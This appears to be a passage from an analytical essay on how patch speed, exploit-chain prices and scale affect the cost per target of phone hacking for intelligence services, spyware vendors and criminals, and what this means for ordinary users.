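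The result also depends on both services paying the same F. When λ is 4, the ratio would stay at 10.5 only if the small service paid about $324,000 per chain while the large one paid $500,000. The small service might pay less if it had fewer salaries and less secrecy to pay for. But it seems more likely to pay more, because the large service has more computing power and more techniques to reuse. If the small service paid $1 million per chain, its cost per target would be more than 32 times the large service's.

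The most important assumption is that neither service changes its number of targets. If each instead kept its original yearly budget after chains became cheaper and fixing became faster, the large service's $10 million would cover 1,600 people, at $6,250 each. The small service's $5.25 million would cover 650, at about $8,100 each. The small service would then spend only 1.3 times as much per target, so the large service's cost advantage would almost disappear.

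A government with a long list of people it distrusts, or a criminal group that will attack anyone, can spread the cost by attacking more people. A government that cares about five exiled critics has no use for 645 more targets, but it could buy from a spyware vendor that serves 20 such governments and pays $25,000 per target. Buying becomes more attractive as the cost of working alone rises towards 16 times the vendor's cost per target. Faster fixing of flaws would then strengthen the vendors as well as the largest states.

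### Why old flaws escape the result

Faster fixing makes it harder to keep vulnerabilities secret, but an attacker using n-days relies on ones that are already public. On phones that never get the fix, λ and the risk of burning the chain hardly matter. The cost per victim is roughly the cost of the chain divided by the number of people the attacker can reach before owners update or replace their phones.

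The advantage of scale may then belong to criminals. In the example with faster fixing, an intelligence service with 100 targets would pay $25,000 per target in chain costs. A criminal group that spent the same $500,000 on an n-day chain, and used it on as many devices as the Coruna campaign reached, would pay about $12 per device. With a leaked kit, it would pay nothing for the exploits. Only the service could get into an up-to-date phone, but a leading actor's superior zero-days don't keep criminals out of old ones.

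The NCSC said in November that even state-linked hackers often exploited flaws for which a patch was available but not yet installed. An attacker doesn't need the best exploit to break into an unpatched system, so a leading service has little advantage over a competent criminal on such targets, and its lead is largest against the newest defences.

### What the lead means for ordinary users

The same change in the lead can leave ordinary users safer or less safe. The last two rows of the cost table have the same ratio. In one, fixing speeds up while chains stay expensive, so everyone's zero-day attacks cost more. In the other, chains become so much cheaper that faster fixing only partly offsets the drop. The large service then pays $25,000 per target instead of $100,000, and may attack people who weren't worth the higher price.

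Cheap chains could also make the strongest attackers less careful. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki suggest that a larger supply of exploits could make attackers care less about operational security, the effort they put into staying hidden. In the earlier example, a $500,000 chain cuts the expected loss from attacking the security researcher from $1 million to $100,000. A service that once reserved its exploits for ministers and generals might also target their drivers and the drivers' families.

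If open models help weaker attackers catch up, the leading actors' advantage shrinks and ordinary users are worse off. Criminal groups want access to ordinary people's bank accounts, while the NSA has little interest in most of them. A criminal group that could build even a mediocre exploit chain would therefore be more dangerous to ordinary users than a leading service that became twice as good. Dissidents in poorer states face a different problem, because a government that could never have afforded to watch them may now be able to.

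The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they can monitor and change their own systems, though it warns that the advantage is "not a given". This applies more to companies than to phone owners, because a phone's maker has most of that control. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

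People with current phones and automatic updates would be best off if flaws were fixed so quickly that only a few rich intelligence services could keep a working exploit chain. Those services would then have a larger lead over other attackers than ever, but most people would have little to fear unless one of them targeted them personally. People with unsupported phones would not get this protection.
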